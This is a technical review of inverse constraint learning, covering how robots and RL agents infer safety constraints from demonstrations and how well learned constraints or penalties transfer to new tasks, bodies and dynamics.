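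Their remedy is to add constraints one at a time. Each covers a single state, action or feature (a property such as the colour of a cell), and the algorithm picks the one that removes the most remaining probability. This greedy search removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size would. It stops when another constraint would barely improve the fit, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrated and predicted behaviour. In the kitchen example, banning the rug reduces this divergence from 1.33 to 0.05. Banning the garden could remove only the last 0.05, which is below their threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm would not ban it.

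On a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm recovered constraints on states, actions and features. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the goal would almost never make that move anyway. Lowering the threshold increased the number of false constraints, and adding demonstrations reduced it.

Scobee and Sastry then applied the algorithm to colleagues' data on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They inferred the reward from walks across the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also banned three cells that were not part of it. Its formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes, and the algorithm cannot learn a constraint that even one demonstration violates.

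### Why one set of demonstrations fits many constraints

A threshold determines how much to forbid, but the robot can't use it to tell whether the garden is safe. This matters little while the task stays the same, but if the next task is to fetch herbs from the garden, a needless ban makes it impossible. A harmless thing that the learned constraint forbids, such as the garden in this case, is a spurious hazard. The opposite error is a missed danger, which the constraint fails to forbid. If the garden path is icy but the person giving the demonstrations never had a reason to go that way, the robot can't learn about the ice from them.

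In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) count only false constraints when they test constraint recovery. They argue that counting missed ones would be misleading, since demonstrations may contain no information about cells far from any reasonable path. This is a fair way to judge the inference itself, but for transfer a missed constraint is more dangerous than a false one, and a new goal might send the agent to those cells.

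The reward is another source of ambiguity. Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. The person may simply dislike the feel of the rug, in which case the robot could safely cross it. Most methods avoid this problem by taking the reward as given. If that reward leaves out something she cares about, these methods will wrongly infer a constraint from her preference.

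Even the right reward and unlimited demonstrations would leave some doubt about what the constraint forbids. Qadri and colleagues prove that an optimal expert behaves the same way whether the constraint forbids only failures or also every state from which failure is inevitable. For example, a careful person neither breaks plates nor lets them fall, so an observer cannot tell whether the constraint forbids only breaking them or dropping them too. Under idealised conditions, they prove that the classifier forbids both failures and the states that inevitably lead to them, since an unconstrained learner sometimes visits these states and the expert never does. Demonstrations from several tasks, which Kim and colleagues use, can narrow the possibilities, but they do not remove this ambiguity if all the tasks share the same dynamics.

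### Transfer to a different body

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of candidate constraints with a neural network $\zeta$, so that the method could handle robots with continuous movements. The network gives each state and action a value near 1 if it seems permissible and near 0 if it does not. The value of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is the product of the values of its steps. Training follows the gradient

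$$\nabla \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \log \zeta(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla \log \zeta(\hat\tau_j),$$

where the $\tau_i$ are the expert's trajectories and the $\hat\tau_j$ are the learner's. The first sum makes the expert's behaviour more permissible, and the second makes the learner's behaviour less so. Where both behave alike, the two sums tend to cancel. An extra term favours constraints that forbid little.

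In the source task, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant earned reward for moving away from its starting point. Walking backwards is easier for it than walking forwards, so the researchers blocked the region behind it, where its $x$-coordinate is below −3. The learner inferred this constraint from demonstrations and then matched the expert. A comparison method adapted from imitation learning also matched the expert. A plain classifier, trained to separate expert trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent, did much worse.

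Anwar and colleagues then transferred the learned constraints to two other agents. One was a point robot rewarded for moving counter-clockwise in a large circle, which changed both the goal and the body. Because the point robot has no legs, they relearned the constraint for this test using only the Ant's position. The other was the Ant with two legs disabled, which changed its body and dynamics. Neither transfer used new demonstrations, but both agents had to train new policies under the learned constraint.

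With the constraint from the new method, both agents performed as well as an expert. With the constraint from either comparison method, they never entered the blocked region, but they earned less reward than an agent with no constraint, which itself earned little because each episode ended at the first violation. The constraints from both comparison methods evidently ruled out a lot of harmless behaviour.

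One of them had matched the expert on the original Ant, so good performance in the source task is poor evidence that a constraint will transfer. This is probably because a constraint that permits only what the expert does in the source task can work well there, yet forbid behavior that a new goal requires. An evaluation that counted only violations would have missed this problem and rated both comparison methods as perfectly safe.

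The experiment is also an easy case because the true constraint is a straight line that depends on one coordinate, and that coordinate means the same thing for every body. Transfer is harder if the constraint depends on how quickly a robot can stop or turn. Qadri and colleagues trained the multi-task version of the loop on about 200 demonstrations of a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle. For a car with strong control over its speed and steering, the inferred region was close to the obstacle. They observe that earlier studies often used agile robots like this one, which hid the dependence on dynamics.

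They also work out what should happen when such a constraint is transferred between robots that differ only in agility. A constraint from a perfectly agile robot describes just the obstacle, so a clumsier robot can use it without excess caution. An agile robot using a clumsy robot's constraint stays further from the obstacle than it needs to. So does a very clumsy robot using a moderately agile robot's constraint, because it has to avoid every state from which it would drift into the region the constraint forbids, even if it could still have missed the obstacle. In some cases, no useful policy may satisfy the transferred constraint.

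In this analysis, the inferred region always contains the obstacle, so a policy that fully obeys the constraint is never less safe after transfer. This does not protect a robot while it is still learning, because a robot with poor control can be just outside the inferred region and already unable to stop.

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under several different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every inferred constraint forbids, but they did not test this. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite related work showing that inferred rewards can transfer to new dynamics if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Their method chooses the dynamics under which to collect the next demonstrations, and it needs significantly fewer demonstrations.

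### Transfer to new goals and objects

Glazier and colleagues transferred learned constraints from one grid to another. They call a constraint soft if violating it carries a finite penalty. In their tests, the penalty was 50 and the reward for reaching the goal was 10. From 50 demonstrations on one grid, their method learned a penalty for each cell, each type of move and each colour. They then generated a new grid of the same size with a different start, goal and layout of coloured and constrained cells. The agent had the same set of moves on both grids, and the same 10% chance of making a random move instead of the intended one.

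Across 50 random grids, a learner that began with the old penalties improved faster, earned more reward and matched the demonstrations more closely than one that started from scratch. However, each new grid came with 50 demonstrations of its own, so the test measures how much the old penalties help further learning, not zero-shot transfer. The learner with transfer had also seen twice as many demonstrations in total, which may explain its better final result. Penalties for colours and moves were still useful on the new grid, but most penalties for particular cells would have been in the wrong place.

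Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, tried to separate the constraint from the old goal. They do not assume that the task reward is known. Their method infers a total reward $r$ from the demonstrations and splits it into two parts:

$$r = r_p + r_c.$$

Here $r_p$ is the task reward and $r_c$ is a penalty that should apply to any task. The designer specifies which features the task reward may depend on, such as the positions of a tray and its destination. Among task rewards that use only those features, the method looks for the one whose policy is closest to the policy for the total reward. The rest of the total reward becomes the constraint. The task reward accounts for as much of the behaviour as it can, which leaves less of the old goal in the constraint. For a new task, the designer writes a new $r_p$, and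 the agent trains with the old $r_c$ as its constraint. The constraint's threshold is the largest penalty at any step in the demonstrations.

In simulation, the robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting it by more than 15 degrees. After 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, Jang and colleagues tested the learned constraint in 6,000 environments with three types of object. Half of the environments had randomly chosen starts and goals. The method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials and beat the next best method, by Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72%. The older method's success rate fell sharply when the object was new.

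A separate test on simple reaching tasks suggests why. The new method's constraints had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while those from the comparison methods were highly correlated with it, so they still contained part of the old goal. Such constraints partly conflict with an agent's pursuit of a new goal.

Jang and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm. After 16 demonstrations with the bar-shaped object, the arm learned to carry a T-shaped one without tilting it far. In another task, it moved a ball along a new curved wall at the right distance, using a constraint learned in simulation. The robot stayed the same in both tasks, while the object or the wall changed and the tray's start and destination varied. Neither target task required new demonstrations. These results are encouraging, but Jang and colleagues describe the real-world tests as qualitative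 and give no success rate for them. The demonstrations in the tray task also came from a policy trained for six hours with the true constraint, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with human demonstrations.

*Inverse constraint learning* usually assigns costs to individual states and actions, which makes it hard to express rules about the order of events. *ILCL* (2025) learns such rules as formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. In four simulated benchmarks, it had lower violation rates than five other methods in the training environments. In a qualitative test, a robot used a rule about stable contact, learned in simulation, to put a peg into a shallow hole in new real-world settings.

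Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, address a weakness in the update that Anwar and colleagues use. When the learner and the expert visit the same safe states, the update pushes the network in opposite directions and may forbid what the expert did. Peng and Billard instead treat the learner's states as unlabelled, because a trajectory that earns more than the demonstration probably breaks the constraint somewhere, but most of its states may be harmless. Their method marks a state as forbidden only if it is further than a chosen distance from the demonstrated states, then trains a classifier to separate the forbidden states from the demonstrated ones. In a test of inferring a speed limit, the resulting policy violated the limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for the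 method of Anwar and colleagues.

In the transfer test, a robot arm that had learned to avoid four cups on a table had to avoid them while moving from new starting points to new goals. The cups, the arm and its dynamics stayed the same. The transfer was zero-shot because the controller steered around the learned region without new demonstrations or further training. The arm still avoided the cups, but the paper gives no numbers for this test.

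Peng and Billard measured the accuracy of the inferred constraint in a simulated reaching task. Two versions of their method identified 94% and 99.9% of the points that were truly forbidden, but only 48% and 42% of the points they marked as forbidden really were. More than half of the region marked as forbidden was therefore safe. An arm that only has to pass by can take a detour, but it cannot reach a goal inside this wrongly forbidden space. Increasing the distance threshold would free some of this space at the risk of missing real dangers. Peng and Billard admit that choosing the threshold can be tricky, and they consider some parameter of this kind generally unavoidable because infinitely many constraints are valid solutions.

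## How varied must demonstrations be for an inferred constraint to hold on new tasks?

A robot that learns constraints by watching a person carry plates could infer that it must avoid the garden as well as the rug, even though the garden is harmless. Kim and colleagues attribute such needless bans to the way the learner explores. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep the policy slightly random, so over time the learner visits every state it can reach, while the expert visits only a few of them. The cost function that best separates the learner's behavior from the expert's therefore forbids every state the expert did not visit, dangerous or not.

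Demonstrations of other tasks can correct this. If the robot also watches the person fetch herbs, it sees her walk through the garden and can rule out a ban on the garden. A ban on the rug is still consistent with the demonstrations if she avoids the rug on both errands.

### One constraint for many tasks

Kim and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. The tasks differ only in their rewards, which the algorithm knows. Training alternates between the same two steps as the single-task loop, but there is now one policy for each of the $K$ tasks and one cost function for all of them:

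$$\hat\pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi} J_{r_k}(\pi) \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; J_{\hat c}(\pi) \le 0, \qquad\quad \hat c \leftarrow \arg\max_{c \in \tilde{\mathcal F}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( J_c(\hat\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_E^k) \Big).$$

Each policy $\hat\pi_k$ optimizes its own reward $r_k$, and the cost function must separate all $K$ learners from all $K$ experts $\pi_E^k$ at once. The set $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ contains only cost functions under which every expert stays within the limit, so it excludes a ban on the garden once any expert has walked through it. Costs may be negative, so a limit of zero does not require zero cost at every step. The published algorithm also includes the policies from earlier rounds, which keeps the cost function from changing too abruptly.

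Kim and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze with ten tasks. In each task, the Ant robot had to walk from one of two starting points on the left to a different cell in the right-hand column. The Ant could pass through the walls, but every step inside a wall had a cost of 1. The learner had only the ten rewards and the experts' trajectories, not this cost.

A network trained on a single task marked nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. The researchers then trained ten networks, one per task, and combined their outputs by taking either the average or the maximum in each cell. Neither method gave a reasonable map, probably because when only one expert uses a corridor, the demonstrations for the other nine networks don't show that it is open. If all nine mark it as a wall, the average is 0.9, well above the cut-off of 0.5, and the maximum is 1. The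 paper does not report a third option, forbidding only the cells that all ten networks forbid. That would open the corridor, but it would also remove any real wall that even one network had missed.

One network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls. After one round, the learner's policies matched the experts in both reward and violations. However, Kim and colleagues tested the learner on the same ten tasks for which it had expert data, so the experiment included no new task. Because the recovered map resembles the real maze, the learner would probably cope with an eleventh goal in the same column. A task starting in a dead end that no expert had entered would be harder, since the network has no safe examples from there.

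### How many tasks would be enough?

Recovering the constraint exactly takes far more than ten tasks. If a policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, its expected cost is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The constraint is then a flat boundary between safe and unsafe policies, in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. Just as three points determine a plane in three-dimensional space, $|S||A|$ points determine this boundary when there are $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. Each point must be an expert policy that lies exactly on the boundary.

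Kim and colleagues' condition therefore requires $|S||A|$ different experts. Each must be optimal but able to earn more without the constraint, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. The route planner in the maze experiment uses a ten-by-ten grid and four directions of movement, so even this simplified version of the maze would need 400 experts.

They consider exact recovery an unnecessarily strong goal, because an agent needs correct costs only where its tasks lead it. Their second result assumes that tasks come at random from some fixed distribution. For any candidate cost function, one can measure how far the learner's cost exceeds the expert's on the tasks observed so far, and use this to estimate the average excess over all tasks. Let $T$ be the number of steps in an episode and $|\mathcal F|$ the number of candidates. According to the proof, all of these estimates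 are within $\epsilon$ of the truth, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of tasks satisfies

$$K \ge \frac{2T^2}{\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{2|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and the designer wants 95% confidence that the error is at most 0.1 units of cost per step, so that $\epsilon = 0.1\,T$. She then needs about 2,100 tasks. A million candidates would raise this only to about 3,500, but halving the acceptable error would quadruple the number of tasks needed. With ten tasks and 1,000 candidates, the bound on the error is about $1.46\,T$. If costs run from 0 to 1, even a learner that did the worst possible thing at every step would exceed a faultless expert's total cost by only $T$, so the bound gives no useful assurance for an experiment of this size.

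Bounds of this kind cover the worst case, and the maze result suggests that far fewer tasks can be enough in practice. But the guarantee is looser than the chosen tolerance, because the final bound on the learner's violations adds up several of these errors. It comes to about three times the tolerance, plus a term for imperfect optimisation. The bound is also an average over tasks, so the agent could still be dangerous on a rare one. It covers only new tasks from the same distribution as the old ones, which would exclude a household robot's first request of an unfamiliar kind.

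### What demonstrations leave open

In 2018, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* had already posed the problem of learning one constraint from several tasks, and it counted how much each demonstration reveals. Its example is a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped obstacle. Each of the 25 cells may be safe or unsafe, which gives about 33.5 million possible constraints. A demonstration shows that the cells on its path are safe and that every shorter path between the same two points crosses at least one unsafe cell. The table shows how many possible constraints remain.

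| Evidence used | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe paths only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Safe paths and rejected shortcuts | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

No further demonstration can distinguish between the last three candidate constraints, because they differ only in two cells, and every shortcut that passes through one of these cells also passes through the other. The robot can therefore infer that at least one of the two cells is unsafe, but not which.

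The paper also proves that demonstrations can identify with certainty only the outer layer of an unsafe region, no thicker than the distance the agent can cover in one step. To be sure that a state is unsafe, the agent needs a forbidden path on which it knows every other state to be safe, so the unsafe state must be one step away from safe ones. A complete outer layer would be enough for an agent that moves at the same speed, because it could not reach the interior without landing in the layer, but a faster agent might step over it.

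The features used to describe the environment can matter more than the number of demonstrations. In another of the paper's experiments, a mobile robot must cross hilly ground without slipping, and it slips on slopes of 0.05 or more. With slope as the only feature, the method recovered this limit exactly from one demonstration. Because the limit is on slope rather than location, it also applies to new hills.

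Kim and colleagues similarly found that 20 demonstrations of one task were enough to recover the true limit when they specified that the constraint was a limit on the Ant's speed or a straight line it must not cross. With noisy demonstrations, the algorithm did not recover the exact limit, but the learner was still as safe as the experts and got more reward. This approach works only if the designer knows in advance which features matter.

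They also compared their method with the 2018 one, which requires known dynamics and samples whole trajectories that would outperform the demonstration. Such sampling is impractical for the Ant, whose state has 30 dimensions and whose episodes last over 1,000 steps, so they replaced it with a search over policies. With this change, the older method's error on the position limit was 0.311, while the new method's was close to zero. Because of the substitution, this comparison does not show how the original method performs on the small problems it was designed for.

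### Learning from mixtures of safe behaviour

These methods all require knowledge of what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. Lindner and colleagues drop this requirement in CoCoRL (convex constraint learning for reinforcement learning), which uses the fact that a mixture of safe policies is also safe when the constraint limits average cost. If two drivers both stay within the limits, a driver who flips a coin before each trip to choose which one to imitate also stays within them on average.

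CoCoRL describes each policy by its expected total for each of several features, such as how often the car speeds, and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features. The convex hull of the demonstrations contains every possible mixture of them. With two features, it is the area inside a string pulled tight around the demonstrations. Each edge of the hull becomes a cost with its own limit, so a standard constrained algorithm can search inside the hull for the policy that earns the most under a new reward. The method transfers limits rather than a fixed penalty because, as Lindner and colleagues prove, there may be no single penalty that suits every task. The demonstrators must be safe but need not be optimal.

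This example uses two of the limits from the paper's driving experiment, with invented drivers and rewards. A car may exceed the speed limit on at most 20% of steps and may follow another car too closely on at most 20%. The robot does not know these limits, but it has watched a careful driver who does neither, a speeder who breaks the speed limit on 20% of steps but keeps his distance, and a tailgater who follows too closely on 20% of steps but never speeds. Their convex hull is a triangle in which the two percentages add up to at most 20.

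The robot's new task is to take a late passenger to the station. Its reward is 20 times the share of steps on which it speeds plus 20 times the share on which it tailgates. The best policy within the true limits does each on 20% of steps and earns 8, while the best policy inside the triangle earns 4.

| Demonstrations | Best reward inside the hull | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Careful driver, speeder and tailgater | 4 | 4 |
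| These three and a driver who does both on 15% of steps | 6 | 2 |
| These three and a driver who does both on 20% of steps | 8 | 0 |

For an inferred constraint to hold on a new task, the demonstrations must reach the limits in the direction that task pushes the agent. A thousand more drivers who only speed or only tailgate would not help, because the robot needs to see someone do both. If the passenger cared only about speeding, the original three drivers would be enough.

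Lindner and colleagues prove that the lost reward eventually disappears if the demonstrators are optimal, all rewards are weighted sums of the features, and the old and new rewards come from the same distribution. If the true safe set has $v$ corners, the probability of losing any reward is at most $\delta$ once the number of demonstrations reaches

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/v)}{\ln(1-\delta/v)}.$$

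The true safe set in the example is a square, and 95% confidence with its four corners takes about 350 demonstrations. With 100 corners, it takes about 15,200. The number of corners can grow very quickly as the designer adds features, so a more detailed description of the world requires much more varied demonstrations.

In their first experiments, Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in ten-by-ten gridworlds with 100 random seeds. Its policies were consistently safe and approached the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. They remained safe when the goals changed, and also when the agent learned the constraints in a grid where it made a random move 20% of the time and then used them in one without random moves.

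When only the goals changed, though, a much simpler baseline performed exactly as well. It stored the demonstrated policies and picked whichever earned the most under the new reward. This was enough because a reward that is a weighted sum of the features always reaches its maximum at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstration. When the dynamics changed, the baseline became unsafe because the old policies then had different results, but CoCoRL could look for new policies that met the old limits.

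The driving experiments used a simulated four-way junction and five random seeds. In one test, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the agent then had to go straight. In another, the agent learned from demonstrations among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL earned high rewards, and every policy it found inside the hull was safe, meaning it stayed within the true limits, which allow a collision on up to 5% of steps.

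Sometimes the search found no policy inside the hull, probably because the hull was too small. The car then switched to a default controller that stopped before the junction and received no reward. The designers already knew that stopping was safe, so in these cases the demonstrations contributed nothing to the car's safety.

### Does the hull allow real generalisation?

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe. They argue that the learner can only replay what the experts did, so it cannot generalise meaningfully and may perform very badly on a new task. But Lindner and colleagues prove that nobody can guarantee the safety of a larger set without further assumptions, because for every policy outside the hull, some constraint fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy.

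The trip to the station illustrates both claims. A policy that speeds on 20% of steps and tailgates on 20% is within the true limits and earns 8, but CoCoRL forbids it and loses half of that reward. However, the three drivers could have behaved the same way under a rule that speeding and tailgating together must not exceed 20%, and this policy would be at twice that limit.

A designer who assumes that each feature has its own limit could recover the whole square from the same three drivers. Kim and colleagues make this kind of assumption when they restrict the cost functions their algorithm may consider. Such an assumption lets the agent do more with the same demonstrations, but it is safe only if it is true.

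In the driving test, the agent learned to go straight from drivers who never did. This appears to refute the objection, but the result depends on which features Lindner and colleagues used, a choice they describe in an appendix. The simulator has nine features, three of which record whether the car reached its goal by turning left, going straight or turning right. For constraint inference, they used only the four that record speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. If they had included the goal features, every demonstration, and therefore every mixture of demonstrations, would have had a total of zero for going straight. The hull would then have ruled out going straight no matter how many left and right turns the agent had seen. They acknowledge that using all the features would require more demonstrations, and more diverse ones.

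The objection is therefore largely correct when the features describe the task as well as the danger, as in the gridworlds, where the features were the frequencies of every action in every cell. It is wrong when a designer has already separated the features that measure danger from those that describe the goal. In the driving test, the constraint generalised in large part because a person had made that separation before any learning began.

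Lindner and colleagues show that if the demonstrators are known to be optimal, some policies outside the hull are certainly unsafe, because a demonstrator would have preferred them had they been allowed. The safety of the other policies outside the hull is uncertain, and the researchers suggest using these policies to decide which demonstrations to collect next. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, take a less strict approach, balancing conservatism against trajectories that promise a high reward but may include unsafe steps.

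### When demonstrators are clumsy or follow different rules

Demonstrations can also vary in unhelpful ways, because some people are inefficient. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) infers limits on total cost from a known reward, and its authors expect that suboptimal demonstrations would lead their method to a different constraint, under which those demonstrations would be optimal. A person who takes the long way round out of habit would then teach the robot that the short way is forbidden. Demonstrators with other habits could correct this, because one person safely taking the short way is enough to show that it is allowed.

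*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* accounts for inefficient demonstrations by treating rejected shortcuts as less certain to be unsafe. In a test with a human steering in a driving simulator, the method classed a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was at least 10% lower than that of the human's path. It gave paths closer in cost a lower probability of being unsafe. The resulting map had the largest error of any experiment in the paper.

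A demonstrator who breaks the rules is more dangerous. Suppose a fourth driver joins the original three and speeds on 40% of steps. The hull now includes this driver, so the robot can earn 8 on the trip to the station by speeding twice as often as the true limit allows. CoCoRL cannot detect the problem because its guarantee assumes that every demonstration is safe. The multi-task algorithm of Kim and colleagues would have similar trouble. It discards any cost function under which an expert exceeds the limit, so it would discard the true one.

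Liu and colleagues describe a method that Qiao and colleagues proposed in 2023 for learning from experts who obey different constraints. It learns, without labels, to recognise each type of expert by the states and actions in their trajectories. It then assigns each trajectory to the most probable type and infers a separate constraint for each type. Before a robot starts a new task, someone still has to decide which type's constraint it should obey.

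## Does a learned penalty transfer as well as a learned constraint?

Inverse constraint learning is slow partly because it keeps the cost function separate from the reward, so each round requires a new Lagrange multiplier as well as a new policy. It would be simpler to learn a penalty, called a reward correction, add it to the reward and train an ordinary agent on the sum. On the original task, a reward correction can work as well as a separate constraint, but it transfers less reliably to new tasks because its size depends on the old reward.

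### Folding the constraint into the reward

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) starts from the problem that the standard methods solve:

$$\max_{c}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_{\pi}\; J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E) - J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi).$$

Here $J_{r-\lambda c}$ is the expected total of the reward minus the weighted cost, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. For any $c$ and $\lambda$, the learner picks the highest-scoring policy, so the difference is never above zero. It equals zero when no policy beats the expert's. The two outer steps search for a cost function and a multiplier for which this holds.

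The cost function and the multiplier appear only as the product $\lambda c$. If the candidate cost functions include every positive multiple of each candidate, the algorithm can search for the product directly. A cost of 1 per broken plate with a multiplier of 10 then becomes a penalty of 10 per plate. The problem reduces to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, except that part of the reward is already known.

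Hugessen and colleagues compared this simpler approach with the standard method, from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of a blocked region. With a few additions to stabilise training, the simpler approach earned more reward before the first violation and had a lower violation rate on most summary statistics. The most useful addition pushed the penalty towards zero wherever the expert had been. However, the two methods trained their policies with different algorithms, and Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that the simpler approach is always better.

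They also argue that a learned penalty transfers as well as a learned constraint. The penalty differs from a cost function only by a constant factor, so an agent with a new task can treat it as the cost in a constrained problem and find a new multiplier. They did not test this, because they trained and evaluated every agent on the same task.

### The old penalty in a new task

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an agent carries a learned penalty into a new task without changing its size. In its main example, an agent can reach its goal by a safe path or by a more rewarding path that passes through an unsafe state. The expert takes the safe path. To reproduce this choice, the learner attaches a correction of $-1-\beta$ to the unsafe state, where $\beta$ is any positive number. In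 the target task, the unsafe path earns $\beta$ more than before and the safe path earns $\beta$ less. The table shows the case where $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Task and method | Unsafe path | Safe path | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, reward only | 2 | 1 | Unsafe |
| Source, with the correction of −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Safe |
| Target, reward only | 2.5 | 0.5 | Unsafe |
| Target, with the same correction | 1 | 0.5 | Unsafe |
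| Target, with the unsafe state forbidden | Not allowed | 0.5 | Safe |

A penalty keeps the agent safe only if it is larger than the reward the agent gives up by taking the safe path. That reward is 1 in the source task and 2 in the target task. Any penalty above 1 reproduces the expert's behaviour in the source task, so the demonstrations are consistent with a penalty of 1.5, which is too small for the target task.

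The penalty can fail even if the agent's goal stays in the same place. In a second example, an agent on a two-by-five grid can walk straight to its goal through a forbidden cell or take a detour that is two steps longer. The goal is worth 10, and the agent discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.7 per step. With a correction of −3 on the forbidden cell, going straight is worth 1.9 just before that cell, and the detour is worth 2.4. Yue and colleagues then double the value of the goal and make some moves unreliable. Going straight is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. Doubling the goal's value alone would have been enough, since the detour would then be worth 4.8. The agent loses more value by delaying when the goal is worth more, but the penalty stays at 3.

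They generalise this in a theorem. The correction fails when the transfer raises the value of an unsafe action, relative to the safe alternatives, by more than the margin that protected the agent in the source task. The new reward, the new dynamics or the new optimal behaviour can cause this rise.

This does not refute the proposal by Hugessen and colleagues to transfer the learned function as a constraint. If the penalty of 1.5 in the two-path example becomes a cost with a limit of zero, it forbids the unsafe path in both tasks. But not every correction works as a constraint. Yue and colleagues only require a correction to make the expert's policy optimal, so a bonus of 1.5 for the safe path would also qualify, even though it would forbid nothing as a cost function. Hugessen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the learned costs positive, so that they can only discourage the agent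 from going where the expert did not.

A soft constraint also needs a limit in the right units. If the learned penalty is 10 per plate, a limit of 0.2 plates becomes a limit of 2 penalty points. The designer does not know this conversion in advance, but she could estimate it from the demonstrations' average score under the learned function.

### Could a better penalty fit every task?

For a hard constraint, a designer could make the penalty very large. A penalty of 1,000 on the unsafe state would work in both versions of the two-path example and behave almost exactly like a ban. For a soft constraint, such a large penalty makes the agent too cautious. The kitchen robot leaves the dishes alone when the penalty exceeds 60 per plate, even though its owner accepts a few breakages.

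Lindner and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of tasks with the same constraint, no single penalty makes the best safe policy optimal in both. In both of the robot's chores, for example, the best policy within the limit is to stack the plates on one evening in four and carry them one at a time on the others. Without a separate constraint, this mixture is optimal only if both options score the same after the penalty. In the first chore, stacking earns 10 and carrying singly earns 6, so the penalty for stacking must exceed the penalty for carrying singly by exactly 4. In the second, stacking earns 14, so the difference must be 8. If the robot faces the same situation in both chores, no penalty can satisfy both requirements.

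Even a penalty that suits the task would not make the robot safe, because stacking every evening would score as well as the mixture. Lindner and colleagues prove that this defect is unavoidable in some constrained problems, where any reward an algorithm infers from the expert has at least one unsafe optimal policy.

The proof relies on some constrained problems having only randomised solutions, so it matters most for soft constraints, where the best policy often uses its full allowance. With a hard constraint and a bounded reward, the practical difficulty is choosing a penalty large enough for unseen tasks.

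### What a separate cost function costs and guarantees

Yue and colleagues also calculate how much data each approach needs. They assume that the learner can query any state and action, and see both the next state and the expert's choice. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ for a correction,} \qquad \frac{\gamma^2 \sigma^2\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ for a cost function.}$$

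Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions, and $\varepsilon$ the target accuracy. The second bound has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 when $\gamma = 0.7$ and 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

The extra work in learning a cost function is deciding which of the actions the expert avoided need a cost. These are the actions that would have earned more reward than the expert's own choice. The learner must estimate this difference in reward for every action, which is hardest when an unsafe shortcut is only slightly better than the safe route. The quantity $\sigma$ reflects this difficulty because it grows as the smallest difference shrinks. A correction does not require these estimates because it only has to make the expert's policy score best. Both formulas are upper bounds, so their ratio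 does not prove that a cost function needs that much more data.

In return, the cost function comes with a guarantee. Yue and colleagues define a task's danger region as the states and actions that would yield more reward than the expert's behaviour but violate the constraint. They prove that, under a hard constraint and with a small enough estimation error, a transferred cost function keeps the agent out of every part of this region that the source and target tasks share. This holds whatever the new reward is, because a hard constraint allows no violations, however high the reward.

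The guarantee does not cover dangers outside the overlap. When the kitchen robot switches from carrying plates to fetching herbs, the transferred cost function may still keep it off the rug, but it gives no protection on the icy garden path, which was outside the danger region in the first task. The proof also does not limit excess caution. Yue and colleagues observe that blocking everything the expert did not do would trivially ensure safety.

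For soft constraints, the guarantee holds only if the dynamics stay the same and the source task's best policies are also best in the target task, in which case there is little need for transfer. A separate cost function still has an advantage, because changing the reward does not change the cost of a given course of action.

### Four gridworlds and a running robot

Yue and colleagues tested both approaches on four seven-by-seven gridworlds with forbidden cells. In the source tasks, the agent made a random move 5% of the time and the goal was worth 1. In the target tasks, the agent made a random move 10% of the time and the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the gridworld. The reward correction reached good, safe behaviour sooner in the source tasks, but it led to unsafe policies in all four target tasks. With the transferred cost function, violations fell to zero and the reward approached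 the expert's.

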